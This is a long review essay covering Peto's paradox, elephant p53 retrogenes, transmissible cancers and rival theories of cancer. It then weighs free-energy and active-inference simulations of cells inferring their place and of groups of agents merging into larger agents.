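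The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed the same mismatch in the 1970s. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but they do not get vastly more cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, and they usually explain it by proposing that large, long-lived species have evolved stronger defences.

Recent data complicate this pattern. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) drew on 16,049 post-mortem examinations of 292 species and found that cancer becomes more common as adult mass increases, though for malignant tumours this appeared only after controlling for length of pregnancy. Prevalence also varied widely between species, with tumours found in 63% of ferrets but fewer than 1.3% of common porpoises.

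Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, also found more cancer in larger animals, across 263 species, and declared the paradox false. But they estimate that the Asian elephant has only as much cancer as they would expect in an animal a tenth its size, such as a tiger, and attribute this to better control of cell growth. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto's point was only that size makes far less difference than the number of cells would suggest. They are right about this, and a modest increase with size is compatible with very strong selection for defences.

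The size of this modest increase is uncertain. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed the data and found weak links between body mass and malignant tumours in mammals and amphibians, but in mammals, deaths from cancer fell slightly as mass increased. Many species have had so few post-mortems that a true rate of 10% is hard to tell from zero. The studies that Compton and colleagues cite report malignant tumours in 0.4% to 14.6% of Asian elephants. *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* cites an older estimate, based on 644 captive elephants, that about 5% die of cancer, compared with up to 25% of humans.

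Elephants also provide the most famous example of an evolved defence against cancer. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found that African elephants have one ordinary copy of *TP53*, the gene for p53, and 19 retrogenes, which are copies made when a cell turns a gene's RNA back into DNA. Asian elephants have 12 to 17 retrogenes, and the extinct mastodon had 3 to 8. The number rose as the elephants' ancestors grew larger. Elephant cells also kill themselves after less DNA damage than other mammals' cells do. *How elephants beat cancer* reports that this response depended on the retrogenes, and that adding them to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive to DNA damage too.

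Nunney's analysis shows that elephants' extra copies of the p53 gene do not give them 20 times our protection. Normal elephant p53 is 390 amino acids long. A mutation cut the ancestral retrogene's product to 157 before the gene multiplied, and 14 of the 19 copies now encode 88 or fewer. The copies accumulated at about the rate expected from chance alone. Nunney allows that selection may have favoured one or a few of them, which fits both the cell experiments and his estimate of how many extra genes an elephant needs. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* identifies 496 other genes that show signs of selection in the elephant lineage, so the retrogenes are probably a small part of the animal's defences.

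### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A tumour normally dies with its host, so its cells benefit only temporarily from cheating. A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading to new hosts as living cells. Biologists have documented such cancers in 11 species, according to *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)*.

The oldest known transmissible cancer is a venereal tumour of dogs. *Comparative Genetics of Canine and Human Cancers* estimates that it is at least 11,000 years old, so its cells have outlived the dog they came from by thousands of generations. Tasmanian devils have two such cancers, which form tumours on the face. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* used the genomes of 119 tumours to date the first to about 1986 and the second to about 2011. The disease has reduced devil populations by up to 80%.

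These lineages are the clearest evidence that cells of an animal's body can evolve as independent organisms. They also show which forms of enforcement such cells had to overcome. *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* reports that the first devil cancer makes less MHC class I, which helps it avoid the immune system. The second arose in a male, and its Y chromosome may help a host's immune system recognise it. Selection appears to have favoured the loss of that chromosome, among other changes.

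### Three rival accounts of cancer

Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, biologists at Tufts University, proposed the tissue organization field theory in 1999. It reverses the evolutionary puzzle by treating division and movement as every cell's default state, so biologists must explain why cells in a healthy body stay still. In this theory, cancer begins when a tissue stops restraining its cells, and no mutation is needed. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* quotes an earlier version of the idea from the physician David Smithers, who compared cancer to a traffic jam, which nobody could understand by studying engines.

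The theory's best evidence comes from rats. Soto, Sonnenschein and their colleagues removed the milk-duct cells from rats' mammary glands, leaving the supporting tissue, then transplanted duct cells back in. They exposed the duct cells, the supporting tissue, both or neither to a chemical that causes mutations and cancer. *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* (Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) reports that tumours formed only when the supporting tissue had been exposed, whether or not the duct cells had been. A mutation that researchers had blamed for these cancers was also found in untreated rats and was missing from some of the tumours.

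Huang and colleagues add that healthy human tissue is full of supposedly cancer-causing mutations. Skin moles carry them but rarely become cancerous. The mutations are also common in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, but only about 1% of cases progress to cancer.

This refutes the idea that one or two mutations are enough to cause cancer, but the evolutionary account does not depend on it. If several safeguards must fail before cancer develops, most mutated cells should be harmless, and damage to the tissue around them should make cancer more likely. The claim that cancer does not require mutations is much harder to defend. Huang and colleagues accept that leukaemia cells can become resistant to the drug imatinib through a single mutation in the protein it blocks. But if blocking one mutant protein controls the disease, and a mutation that makes the drug ineffective brings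 the disease back, then that protein was driving the disease.

Another theory treats cancer as reversion to an ancestral programme. Huang and his co-authors describe a version in which genes regulate each other in a network with many attractors, stable patterns of gene activity to which a cell returns after small disturbances. Some are the patterns of healthy cell types. Others are left over from the distant past, and a cell that enters one behaves somewhat like a single-celled ancestor. Mutations make it easier for a cell to enter one of these old attractors but don't determine which one, which would explain why very different mutations lead to similar cancers. However, tumours also attract blood vessels and evade immune cells, which no single-celled ancestor had to do. And, as Huang and his co-authors note, much of what cancer cells revive is typical of embryos.

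Levin's "smaller self" theory borrows from both, since it combines a broken link to the tissue with a return to ancient behaviour. None of the theories comes with a complete set of predictions, but they point in different directions:

| Account | Can restored signals normalise a mutated cell? | Will the effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Yes, if the cell still responds to them | Often not, because selection favours cells that stop responding |
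| Tissue organisation | Yes | As long as the tissue is sound |
| Ancestral reversion | Rarely, because few paths lead back | Yes, once the cell is in a stable normal state |
| Smaller self | Yes | As long as the cell stays connected |

### Does normalisation last?

Mutated cells can behave normally. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which liver cancer cells formed a tumour when researchers injected them into a rodent's liver in one mass. When the researchers injected the same number into the spleen, the cells reached the liver one by one and joined the normal tissue. In the 1970s Beatrice Mintz's group put cells from a teratocarcinoma, an embryo-like tumour, into early mouse embryos. The embryos grew into cancer-free mice with descendants of the tumour cells in most of their organs.

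Mintz's mice are the best example of lasting normalisation, but they are not a severe test. Researchers had made the tumour by moving a normal embryo to the wrong place in an adult mouse, so it may have formed without any cancer-causing mutation. The voltage experiments on tadpole tumours lasted only days, so they cannot show whether normalisation lasts.

The main obstacle in human tumours is the number of cells. A tumour a centimetre across contains roughly a billion cells, and producing them takes about a billion divisions. If one division in a million yields a cell that does not respond to the restored signal, such cells will have arisen about 1,000 times before treatment starts. Any one of them can replace the whole tumour in 30 doublings.

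The treatment of one leukaemia fits this reasoning. All-trans retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, makes the cancerous blood cells mature and stop dividing. Most patients went into remission on this drug alone, but they usually relapsed. Doctors now cure most patients by adding arsenic trioxide, which helps to destroy the mutant protein that stopped the cells maturing. So normal behaviour could be restored in cells that still had the mutation, but it usually lasted only when doctors also targeted the mutant protein.

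Tumours can also relapse without new mutations. Huang and colleagues point out that some cells survive treatment in a temporary state that they pass on to their descendants, and the regrown tumour may respond to the same drug again after a break. To distinguish this state from a mutation, researchers could restore a tumour's signals for many cell generations, sequence the cells that escape, and test whether they remain unresponsive after a pause.

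### Where the accounts fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the accounts answer different questions. Hamilton's rule explains why evolution produced cells that respond to the needs of a body, while Levin's theory is about how they do so from moment to moment. A mutation might close a cell's gap junctions and then spread because unconnected cells divide more. That cell would have a smaller self in Levin's terms, and would also be a cheat as Aktipis and colleagues define one. But the pigment cells that invaded tissue in genetically normal tadpoles had no mutation for selection to favour, so disrupted signalling explains their behaviour better than cheating does.

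The evolutionary account also shows that stress sharing works best among cells with shared genes, a condition that Levin's theory takes for granted. Stress sharing depends on anonymous signals, so a cell that leaked stress molecules when nothing was wrong could make its neighbours give way to it. A gene for such false alarms would gain nothing in the long run in a clone, because the cells it exploited would carry the same gene, but it could spread in a mixture of unrelated cells, where the neighbours would have trouble identifying the cell responsible.

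## Body formation modelled as cells inferring their place

Cells that share genes could also share a plan of the body. In *Knowing one's place*, Friston and colleagues gave eight simulated cells identical copies of a generative model. The model lists eight places in a small body with a head, trunk and tail, and the chemical signals a cell would sense at each place. Each cell starts without a place and has to infer one from the other cells' signals, but those signals are informative only once the other cells have found their own places. Friston and colleagues argue that the cells can solve this circular problem together if each one reduces its own free energy.

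### What each cell computes

The hidden state is which of the eight places a cell occupies. The cell keeps eight numbers, v₁ to v₈, one for each place. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

bₖ = exp(vₖ) / Σₘ exp(vₘ)

These probabilities are the cell's "beliefs", which here just means numbers that guide what it does. The cell senses three things:

- c, the amounts of four signals that it makes itself
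- x, its location, which it reads from fixed chemical gradients outside the group
- λ, the concentrations of the four signals around it

The concentration around cell i depends on what every cell j releases and on the distance dᵢⱼ between them:

λᵢ = τ Σⱼ cⱼ exp(−k dᵢⱼ)

Here k sets how quickly a signal fades with distance. The factor τ grows over time, as if the cells were adding receptors to their surfaces.

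The generative model is in effect a table of the values c\*, x\* and λ\* that a cell would sense at each place in the finished body. Writing o for everything the cell senses and oₖ\* for the table's values at place k, the cell predicts the average of the table's entries, weighted by its beliefs. The prediction error is what remains:

ε = o − Σₖ bₖ oₖ\*

If the noise follows a bell curve, the free energy is roughly

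F = ½ Π₁ ε² + ½ Π₂ v²

with the squares added up over all signals and all places. Π₁ and Π₂ are precisions, or inverse variances. Π₁ sets how much weight the cell gives to its senses, and Π₂ sets how strongly it holds to its starting point of equal odds. Beliefs and actions both change in the direction that lowers F:

dv/dt = −Π₁ (∂ε/∂v) ε − Π₂ v
da/dt = −Π₁ (∂o/∂a) ε

The full version also tracks velocities and accelerations. Under the first equation, a cell shifts its beliefs toward places that would have predicted its signals better. The actions a in the second equation are secretion and movement. A cell that makes less of a signal than it predicts will make more, and it moves along local gradients toward a better match.

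Friston and colleagues suggest that genes encode the table and that signalling inside the cell corresponds to the numbers v. The resulting changes in gene activity determine which signals the cell releases. Two cells in the same place would produce too much of that place's signals and increase the errors of the cells around them, so the group's free energy is lowest when every cell has its own place.

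The table contains the target morphology. A cell can revise its belief about its place, but nothing it senses can change the table, so it has to act to remove any remaining mismatch. *Polynomial Life* (2022) describes the general principle that fixing a belief at high precision makes a system tend to change the world rather than the belief.

### One cell reads one signal

A simplified example with invented numbers uses one signal and three places. The cell expects a signal of 9 in the head, 5 in the body and 1 in the tail, each with a standard deviation of 2. It starts by treating the three places as equally likely, then reads a signal of 6. The probability of this reading at each place is proportional to exp(−(6 − expected)² / 8). Dividing each of these exponential values by their sum gives the cell's new belief about each place.

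| Place | Expected signal | Weight for a reading of 6 | Belief after reading 6 | Belief after then reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 9 | 0.325 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Body | 5 | 0.882 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Tail | 1 | 0.044 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The cell now predicts the average of the three expected values, weighted by its beliefs, which is about 5.9. This is slightly below its reading, so it moves a little way to where the signal is weaker. The weaker reading favours the body over the head, which lowers the prediction again, and the cell keeps moving until it reads 5. If it treats this as new evidence, its belief in the body rises to 0.95. (The simulated cells adjust v gradually instead of applying Bayes' rule in one step.)

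The cell becomes a body cell partly because it was already leaning that way. A statistician would object that it went looking for a reading that agreed with its belief, but the cell isn't trying to discover a place it has had all along. As its belief grows, it also releases more of the body's signals, which changes the signals its neighbours detect and helps them settle elsewhere.

### Assembly and regrowth

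In the 2015 simulation, all eight cells began at the same point with small random differences in their beliefs. They spread out over 32 time steps, each representing several minutes, and took on distinct types at about the eighth step. The result had a recognisable head, trunk and tail, with some errors. Friston and colleagues had stopped the run early to show the remaining uncertainty. The cells were still slightly uncertain between head and body and between body and tail, but not between head and tail.

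To imitate regeneration, the researchers stopped another run after eight steps, cut the group in two and copied the cells in each half. Both halves then reorganised toward a whole body. Cells that had been turning into a tail became less specialised and formed a head, while the head half took longer to reorganise.

This resembles regeneration only in part. The programmers replaced the missing cells themselves, because the cells in the model cannot divide, and they made the cut before the cells had fully specialised. The table also lists fixed locations, so half the usual number of cells would have no instruction to build a smaller body, whereas half of a sea urchin embryo does build one.

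Kuchling, Friston and colleagues (2019), in *Morphogenesis as Bayesian inference*, used the same approach to simulate worms with two heads or two tails. They also gave one cell false "beliefs" about what it should sense and do, to model the first step in cancer. They could cause and correct such errors without changing the generative model.

That may be the wrong explanation for real two-headed planarians. A worm whose target is still normal should grow back with one head when cut again in plain water, unless whatever disrupted its signalling persists. Durant and colleagues found that two-headed worms kept growing two heads. The 2015 paper cited these worms as evidence that a brief treatment can permanently change the target itself.

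### Malformed bodies and a test in frogs

Friston and colleagues also produced malformed bodies by changing how sensitive the cells were to particular signals. Reducing sensitivity to the signal that marks the head gave a smaller head, and reducing sensitivity to another signal stopped body cells from specialising.

*Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* changed precision instead. Some neuroscientists attribute symptoms of schizophrenia and autism to giving too much or too little weight to the senses. The paper looked for the same faults in cells. It again used eight cells, now arranged as a flatworm with a head, a pharynx, an intestine and a tail.

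| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensory precision too high in all eight cells | All became intestinal cells and stayed close together |
| Sensory precision too high in two cells | One head cell stayed near the intestine and never fully specialised |
| The same two cells, with weaker secretion and less sensitivity to other cells' signals | Normal body |
| Strong initial belief, in all eight cells, that they were intestinal | Intestinal for 28 steps, then a partial recovery |
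| Sensory precision too low in all eight cells | The intestinal cells and one of the two pharynx cells failed to specialise |

The paper compares the cluster of intestinal cells to a tumour, but no cell divides in these simulations. The cells only fail to spread out and specialise. The rescue is also less surprising than it looks, because reducing a cell's sensitivity partly cancels the effect of giving its senses too much weight.

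These results fit poorly with the theory that cancer begins when a cell loses contact with its neighbours. Here the faulty cells give too much weight to the signals they receive, and weakening the exchange of signals cures them. The results are closer to those of the tadpole experiments in which blocking gap junctions slightly reduced the number of tumours.

The group then tested a prediction on frog embryos. Active inference theorists often suppose that dopamine adjusts precision in the brain. If it does the same in embryos, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors should cause malformations, including outside the nervous system. The researchers treated *Xenopus* embryos with one such drug, thioridazine, in six trials of 100. In total, 81 treated embryos had abnormal faces, compared with none of the controls, and 76 had swellings caused by fluid, compared with nine of the controls. But the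 results varied greatly between trials. One trial accounted for 55 of the abnormal faces and 46 of the swellings, while another had no abnormal faces.

Even if the effect is real, it barely tests the model. Pinet and colleagues had already deformed tadpole faces with thioridazine in 2019. In the simulations, precision that is too high or too low causes defects, so almost any harmful change to dopamine signalling would have counted as a success. Many drugs also deform embryos for reasons unrelated to inference. According to the paper, its models lack the detail to predict which defects a particular disturbance will cause.

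### Is there any inference in the cell?

The mathematics behind the simulation applies to any randomly fluctuating system that has a Markov blanket and settles into a steady long-run distribution of states. Friston and colleagues write that the internal states of such a system "will appear to engage in Bayesian inference". *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics* (2023) likewise says only that active states will "look as if" they are trying to fulfil predictions. The 2022 paper calls such descriptions "purely technical" and says they can apply to large molecules.

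At this level of generality, inference is a way of describing cells. A result that applies to a large molecule as well as a cell cannot explain what cells do that molecules don't. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that variational free energy is only a mathematical construct, so the biological content must come from elsewhere. In these simulations, it comes from the table of places, which the programmers wrote.

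The particular model implies a stronger, testable claim. If a cell works this way, something inside it should track how far it has committed to each place, something else should track the signals it expects, and the difference between expected and actual signals should drive both gene activity and movement. Biologists could look for these quantities, but the simulations do not show which molecules would carry them.

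Brückner and Tkačik (2025), in *Marr's three levels for embryonic development*, distinguish the information processing in an embryo, the algorithm that carries it out, and the genes and physical forces that implement the algorithm. A cell might solve an inference problem at the first of these levels even if no molecule in it represents a probability.

Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Tells Cells What They Are* (2019) describes how researchers inferred the positions of cells in fruit-fly embryos. They measured the activity of four "gap genes" at known positions, then used Bayes' rule to estimate a cell's position from its gene activity. With all four genes, the estimates were accurate to within a single cell, but two or three genes were not enough. So the four genes carry the information a cell would need to infer its place, and the expected values came from measurements instead of a programmer's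 choice. But the researchers did this calculation themselves, and it did not require cells to move or to minimise free energy.

The physicist Arto Annila objects to describing cells as making inferences. In *The art of abstraction*, a comment on the 2019 paper, Annila (2019) writes that a developing system "does not know where it is on its way". He says a cell moves along a chemical gradient until the gradient vanishes, while the model only correlates inputs with outputs. He does credit Kuchling and his co-authors with including how each cell's actions change the signals other cells receive.

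These simulations are easy to overinterpret. In the 2015 run, free energy rose briefly before it fell. Friston and colleagues attributed the rise to the cells spreading out too quickly on the first step, which often happens with nonlinear models. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) says the same rise happens while "each cell figures out what kind of cell it is".

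The model also does not show how a group could have a goal that none of its cells has, because every simulated cell carries the plan of the entire body. *Neural and phenotypic representation* notes that when cells share a generative model, each cell's free energy reaches its minimum where the group's does. The match between the cells' goals and the group's is therefore an assumption of the model, much as evolutionary biologists start with a body of clones.

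### The claimed basis in physics

Kuchling and colleagues also tried to connect the model to the principle of least action. For a thrown ball, the action is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole path. The ball takes a path on which small changes barely alter this total, a rule known as Hamilton's principle. If cells reduced free energy for equally basic reasons, the case for the model would be strong even before anyone compared it with an embryo.

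Radomski and Dołęga (2024) argue in *Forced Friends* that the connection depends on assumptions that may not hold for living things. Hamilton's principle applies to systems that conserve energy, whereas cells constantly lose it. Kuchling and colleagues model this loss as friction proportional to speed, but living things lose energy in more complicated ways. Their model also averages over many particles or cells. Such a group might follow the path of least action only over billions of years, and without a rule for choosing the group, a modeller can keep enlarging it until the result fits.

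Radomski and Dołęga's other two objections are mathematical. One is that Kuchling and colleagues assume that groups of cells have a Lagrangian, a function whose sum along a path is the action. However, the 2015 and 2022 papers use "Lagrangian" for the negative logarithm of a state's probability, which exists for any system with a steady long-run distribution. This answers the objection for those papers, but only because their quantity is different from the energy difference that determines a ball's path.

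The other objection is to the requirement that the system be ergodic, meaning that over unlimited time it visits every possible state in proportion to that state's probability. The 2015 paper also makes this assumption, which is strange for an embryo because it passes through the two-cell stage once and never returns to it.

Radomski and Dołęga also argue that the free-energy principle cannot both be logically equivalent to Hamilton's principle and apply to living things. This rules out the strict equivalence that some free-energy theorists have claimed. But Kuchling and colleagues may not need strict equivalence, since they had already modified Hamilton's principle by adding friction. In one of the passages that *Forced Friends* quotes, they say only that minimising free energy is "related to" least action.

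Radomski and Dołęga accept a weaker connection, in which the two principles have a similar mathematical form. Ohm's law for electric current and Poiseuille's law for fluid in a pipe also share a form, but that doesn't make an experiment on wires proof of anything about water.

In *Integrating variational approaches to pattern formation into a deeper physics* (2020), Kuchling, Friston and colleagues replied to the published comments on their paper, four years before *Forced Friends* appeared. The criticism in *Forced Friends* successfully challenges the idea that physics gives us independent reason to think cells infer their place. It does not refute the simulations, because anyone can use the update equations without believing that physics requires them, but it means that support for the model has to come from measurements of real tissue.

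### Comparison with a gradient model

In a simple gradient model, a cell senses the concentration of a signal and adopts the matching fate. The 2015 model already contains such gradients, because its cells sense their locations from signals outside the group. Friston and colleagues say these gradients are not strictly necessary, but that they fix the body's orientation and make assembly more reliable with more than four cells. When the researchers suppressed the cells' sensitivity to the gradients, the cells failed to specialise. When they increased sensitivity to the vertical gradient, the body was squashed, as a simple gradient model would also predict.

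The model adds cells that move and signal until they fit together. Combining outside instruction with self-organisation is realistic, since Brückner and Tkačik (2026) report that most embryos use both. In early mammalian embryos, for instance, the cells look alike until there are eight, and differences then arise without an obvious outside instruction. But a model in which cells respond to gradients, move and signal to each other could reproduce this behaviour without describing any of it as inference.

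Experiments with noise could distinguish the two accounts. If an experimenter made one signal more variable without changing its average, a cell that weighs signals by their reliability, as Bayesian inference requires, should rely less on that signal and more on others. A cell with fixed thresholds would just make more mistakes. But this prediction does not follow from the published simulations, because the programmers set the precisions by hand and the cells never estimate how noisy a signal is.

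In 2015 Friston and colleagues proposed using dynamic causal modelling to fit their model to measurements of developing tissue. Neuroscientists use this method to estimate the connections in a network and compare rival explanations of the same data, so it could also test the inference model against a gradient model on the same embryos. Nobody seems to have done such a fit since. The 2022 paper still used values chosen by hand, and its frog experiment counted defects without fitting the model to them.

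More recent work, such as *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026), still treats the genome as a generative model, but uses grids of simulated cells that are trained to grow a shape. Programmers no longer have to specify what a cell should sense at each place, though they still choose the shape.

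## When a group of free-energy-minimising agents is itself such an agent

The eight simulated cells shared a goal because each carried a plan of the whole body. Active inference theorists make a broader claim that would also cover parts without such a plan. They argue that if each part of a system has a Markov blanket and minimises its own free energy, then under suitable conditions the parts form a larger system that has its own blanket and also minimises free energy, so tissues would be agents for the same reason that cells are.

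### Blankets of blankets

The construction starts with a list of variables and a table of which ones directly influence which others. The table sorts the variables into "particles", each with an inside and a blanket of sensory and active states. A particle's outside is all the other particles. Its inside does not directly influence its sensory states, and its outside does not directly influence its active states.

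*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) describes how to move up a level, and *Parcels and particles* (Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to brain imaging data. The method first discards every particle's internal states, because particles affect each other only through their blankets. It then simplifies the blankets by keeping only the patterns of activity that die away slowly after a disturbance. These slow patterns become the variables of the next level, and the sorting begins again.

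When two cells are joined by a gap junction, disturbances to their average voltage last longer than disturbances to the difference between their voltages. In the circuit equation for coupled cells, a disturbance to the average fades at the rate g/C, and a disturbance to the difference fades at (g + 2G)/C. If the junction conductance G is ten times the leak conductance g, the difference fades 21 times faster, so someone who measures the cells only occasionally will see a single shared voltage.

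This gap in speed is why theorists say that higher levels constrain lower ones. A fast variable settles before a slow one has moved much, so it adjusts to the slow one as if that were fixed. Physicists call this the enslaving principle. The name is too strong for the two cells, because the current through the junction changes their voltages, while their average voltage has no effect on either cell. Higher levels are also slower "by construction", as Friston and colleagues put it, since the method discards whatever is fast. So if tissues change more slowly than cells, that is not evidence that tissues control cells.

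The method may not give a unique answer either. The researchers had wanted a practical way to divide up brain images, but the theory, including whether the partition is unique, "proved too involved", so they presented the work as a case study. If the same variables can be partitioned in several ways, each partition gives a different list of agents.

### Merging two agents

De Vries works out how to merge agents that an engineer might build into a single agent, using a team of football-playing robots as his example. He divides each robot's sensory and active states into those that interact with the world outside the team and those that interact with its teammates.

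| State of one robot | Example | Role in the merged team |
|---|---|---|
| Outward-facing sensory | Camera view of the ball | Sensory |
| Outward-facing active | Running and kicking | Active |
| Inward-facing sensory | A teammate's signal, as received | Internal |
| Inward-facing active | A gesture calling for the ball | Internal |
| Shared space between robots | Passing lanes | Internal |
| Internal | Beliefs about the ball and other players | Internal |
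| Outside world | Ball, opponents, pitch | External |

The merger needs three conditions:

1. The agents influence each other only through their blankets and the space between them, never directly from inside to inside.
2. Each agent's own inference runs faster than its exchanges with the others, so that its fast fluctuations average out.
3. The group has a steady long-run distribution of states.

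A robot football team may not meet these conditions. An opponent can see a robot wave for the ball, so a state that the merger treats as internal also affects the outside world directly. A match also ends after a fixed time, which makes a steady long-run distribution hard to define. De Vries presents the team as a schematic illustration, not a derivation, and describes the engineering case for active inference as "largely unvalidated".

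Living tissue also fits these conditions poorly. Gap junctions, the mechanism that is supposed to join cells into a larger agent, connect the interiors of neighbouring cells, which looks like exactly the contact that condition 1 forbids. A modeller could count the fluid near the junction as part of the blanket, but Levin's account of how cells join depends on anonymous signals, and the more thoroughly two cells' signals mix, the less reason there is to draw a blanket between them. Strong electrical coupling also makes the exchange between cells faster than each cell's own return to rest, which is the reverse of what condition 2 requires.

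### Two searchers on a ring

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, simulated two agents on a ring of 60 positions and measured free energy for each agent and for the pair. Neither agent knows where it is. At each step, an agent receives a one-bit chemical signal that depends on its position, and can stay put or move one place. It can also observe its partner's distance and last move. Each agent has two equally attractive targets, one shared with its partner and one of its own. Agent A detects the chemical with a probability of up to 0.99, and agent B up to 0.05.

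The researchers then added two capacities. One, which they call theory of mind, lets B learn from A's behaviour. B knows what A wants and assumes that A tends to stay where it wants to be. If A stops five places to the right, B can infer that its own position is probably five places to the left of one of A's targets. A parameter of 0.2 limits how much B trusts this reasoning, which helps stop B from following a partner that is confidently wrong. Even if B were certain of A's position, the evidence would favour the matching place over any other by only 16 to 1. The other capacity, goal alignment, removes both agents' private targets.

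The researchers ran each combination 180 times from different starting positions:

| Added capacity | Weak agent (B) | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | Agents choose shared and private targets about equally often |
| Theory of mind | Reaches a target faster | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment | Slower than with theory of mind alone | Clearly lower free energy |
| Both | Clear improvement, with one sharp belief about the target | Best performance |

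In a typical run with both capacities, A worked out its position after 25 to 50 steps. B wandered until about step 150, when it made sense of A's movements.

The second row is the most relevant to the nesting claim. With theory of mind, B got better at minimising its own free energy, but the group did not get better at minimising the group's. An agent that settles on its private target has succeeded by its own standard, but only the shared target counts towards the group's score.

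For the same reason, removing the private targets improves the group's score almost by definition. Kaufmann and colleagues assigned the shared goals and switched off the private ones themselves, although they write that alignment emerges from the agents' interaction rather than being imposed from outside.

The group is also oddly constructed. To score it, the researchers imagined many copies of the pair, each on its own ring, so that agents in different pairs never meet. They then compared the distribution of all the agents' positions with one centred on the food. The preprint gave this group no sensory or active states. The published version of *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* treats the food positions as the group's sensory states and adds an undefined group action to complete the blanket. The agents behave the same way under both descriptions, so the group's blanket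 comes from the modellers rather than from the agents' behaviour.

*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* simulates a group that does form a boundary. Its 256 neurons move and send signals, and each infers whether it belongs to the inside or the edge of one of two clusters. Neurons that infer they are inside one cluster expect to be far from the other, while edge neurons expect to be between the two. The boundary appears because every neuron's model already describes it, much as the eight cells' models described the body.

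Other work compares a group's model with its members' models. Badcock and colleagues describe a model by Jesse Hoey in which people try to align with a group, and the group's free energy is lowest when members can predict the group about as well as the group can predict them. In *As One and Many* (2025), Waade and colleagues simulated a collective that chose between uncertain rewards, then fitted a single generative model to its choices as if it were one agent. Even in this simple task, the group's model did not follow straightforwardly from the members' models. If that is typical, knowing what each member wants will not be enough to predict what the group will pursue.

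### What the pattern of connections allows

A group can also fail to hold a large pattern because of how its members are connected. *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems* (Sacco, Sakthivadivel and Levin, 2025) proves this for simple physical models. The paper uses thermodynamic free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy), not variational free energy.

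Imagine a long chain of units that all follow one stored pattern, and suppose that a break appears, after which they follow another. Only units near the break are affected, so its energy cost has a fixed upper limit. But the break could occur at any point along the chain, so the entropy it adds grows with the chain's length. The change in free energy is at most

ΔF ≤ ωE − T log[(m − 1)(L − 1)]

Here ω is the number of units that interact at once, E the maximum energy of one such interaction, T the temperature (a measure of noise), m the number of stored patterns and L the length of the chain. With two patterns, T = 1 and ωE = 5, breaks become favourable once the chain has about 150 units. Doubling ωE to 10 raises this length to about 22,000 units. Stronger links allow longer ordered chains, but they cannot prevent disorder in a long enough chain.

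On a flat grid, a break must run all the way around a patch, and the energy it takes grows with the length of the patch's edge, so order can survive if there is little noise. Units can also form tight clusters in which each connects to all the others. Sacco and colleagues show that each cluster can then stay uniform while different clusters follow different patterns, and compare this to a body, whose tissues are coherent although its organs differ. Their proof guarantees this behaviour for clusters of three units if there are more than about ten clusters for every one that changes pattern. For clusters of ten units, there must be several billion clusters for every one that changes pattern. Smaller systems may also behave this way, but the proof does not cover them.

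The paper treats a language model as a chain, because the model produces each word from a limited window of earlier ones, and concludes that it cannot keep to a single stored pattern indefinitely. This result applies to a model that works alone with a fixed window and some randomness. An agent that saves notes and rereads them adds links between distant parts of the chain, and the paper suggests that interacting with an environment can maintain coherence. As it stands, the result also does not apply to a team of AI agents that share a database.

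The result shows that a group of agents could meet all three of de Vries's conditions for a merger and still have no large-scale pattern to maintain. A disordered chain can have a steady state, but that state is disordered.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument for nested agents has four steps:

1. Each part has a blanket and a steady state, and minimises free energy.
2. The parts together have a blanket and a steady state.
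3. So the whole minimises free energy.
4. So the whole is an agent with goals of its own.

The argument doesn't need step 1. If any system with a Markov blanket and a steady state minimises free energy, then step 3 follows from step 2 alone, even if the parts are grains of sand rather than agents. The argument does need proof that the group has a blanket, and that having one is enough to make the group a free-energy-minimising agent.

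In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out that theorists had been using two definitions of a blanket, and prove that neither implies the other. One definition requires that the inside and the outside do not influence each other directly, and the other requires that they are statistically independent once the blanket's present state is known.

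For example, suppose that the weather warms or cools the walls of a house, and the walls warm or cool the rooms, with no direct route from weather to rooms. The rooms' temperature still depends on how warm the walls were an hour ago, and therefore on earlier weather, which can't be fully inferred from the walls' present temperature. Take three such variables in a row, each returning to its average at the same rate, with equal noise, and each pushed equally hard by the one before. The correlation between the first and the last is 0.18, or about −0.04 once the middle one's present value is known. Because the second figure is not exactly zero, the middle variable is only approximately a blanket.

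Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to a step in the original proof that internal states minimise free energy. They argue that even where the step holds, it does not justify interpreting the internal states as performing Bayesian inference. These objections affect the claim that free-energy-minimising agents will appear wherever there is a blanket, which a group would need to be true to become such an agent without being programmed. They do not affect simulations that build free-energy minimisation into the agents from the start, as Kaufmann and colleagues did.

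Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept some of these points but deny that any of them invalidates the principle. They reply that it covers only systems that satisfy both definitions at once, with limits on how the inside and outside circulate around each other. They admit that early versions did not make this explicit. This is a reasonable fix, but it narrows the principle, so anyone who merges two agents must check both definitions again for the pair.

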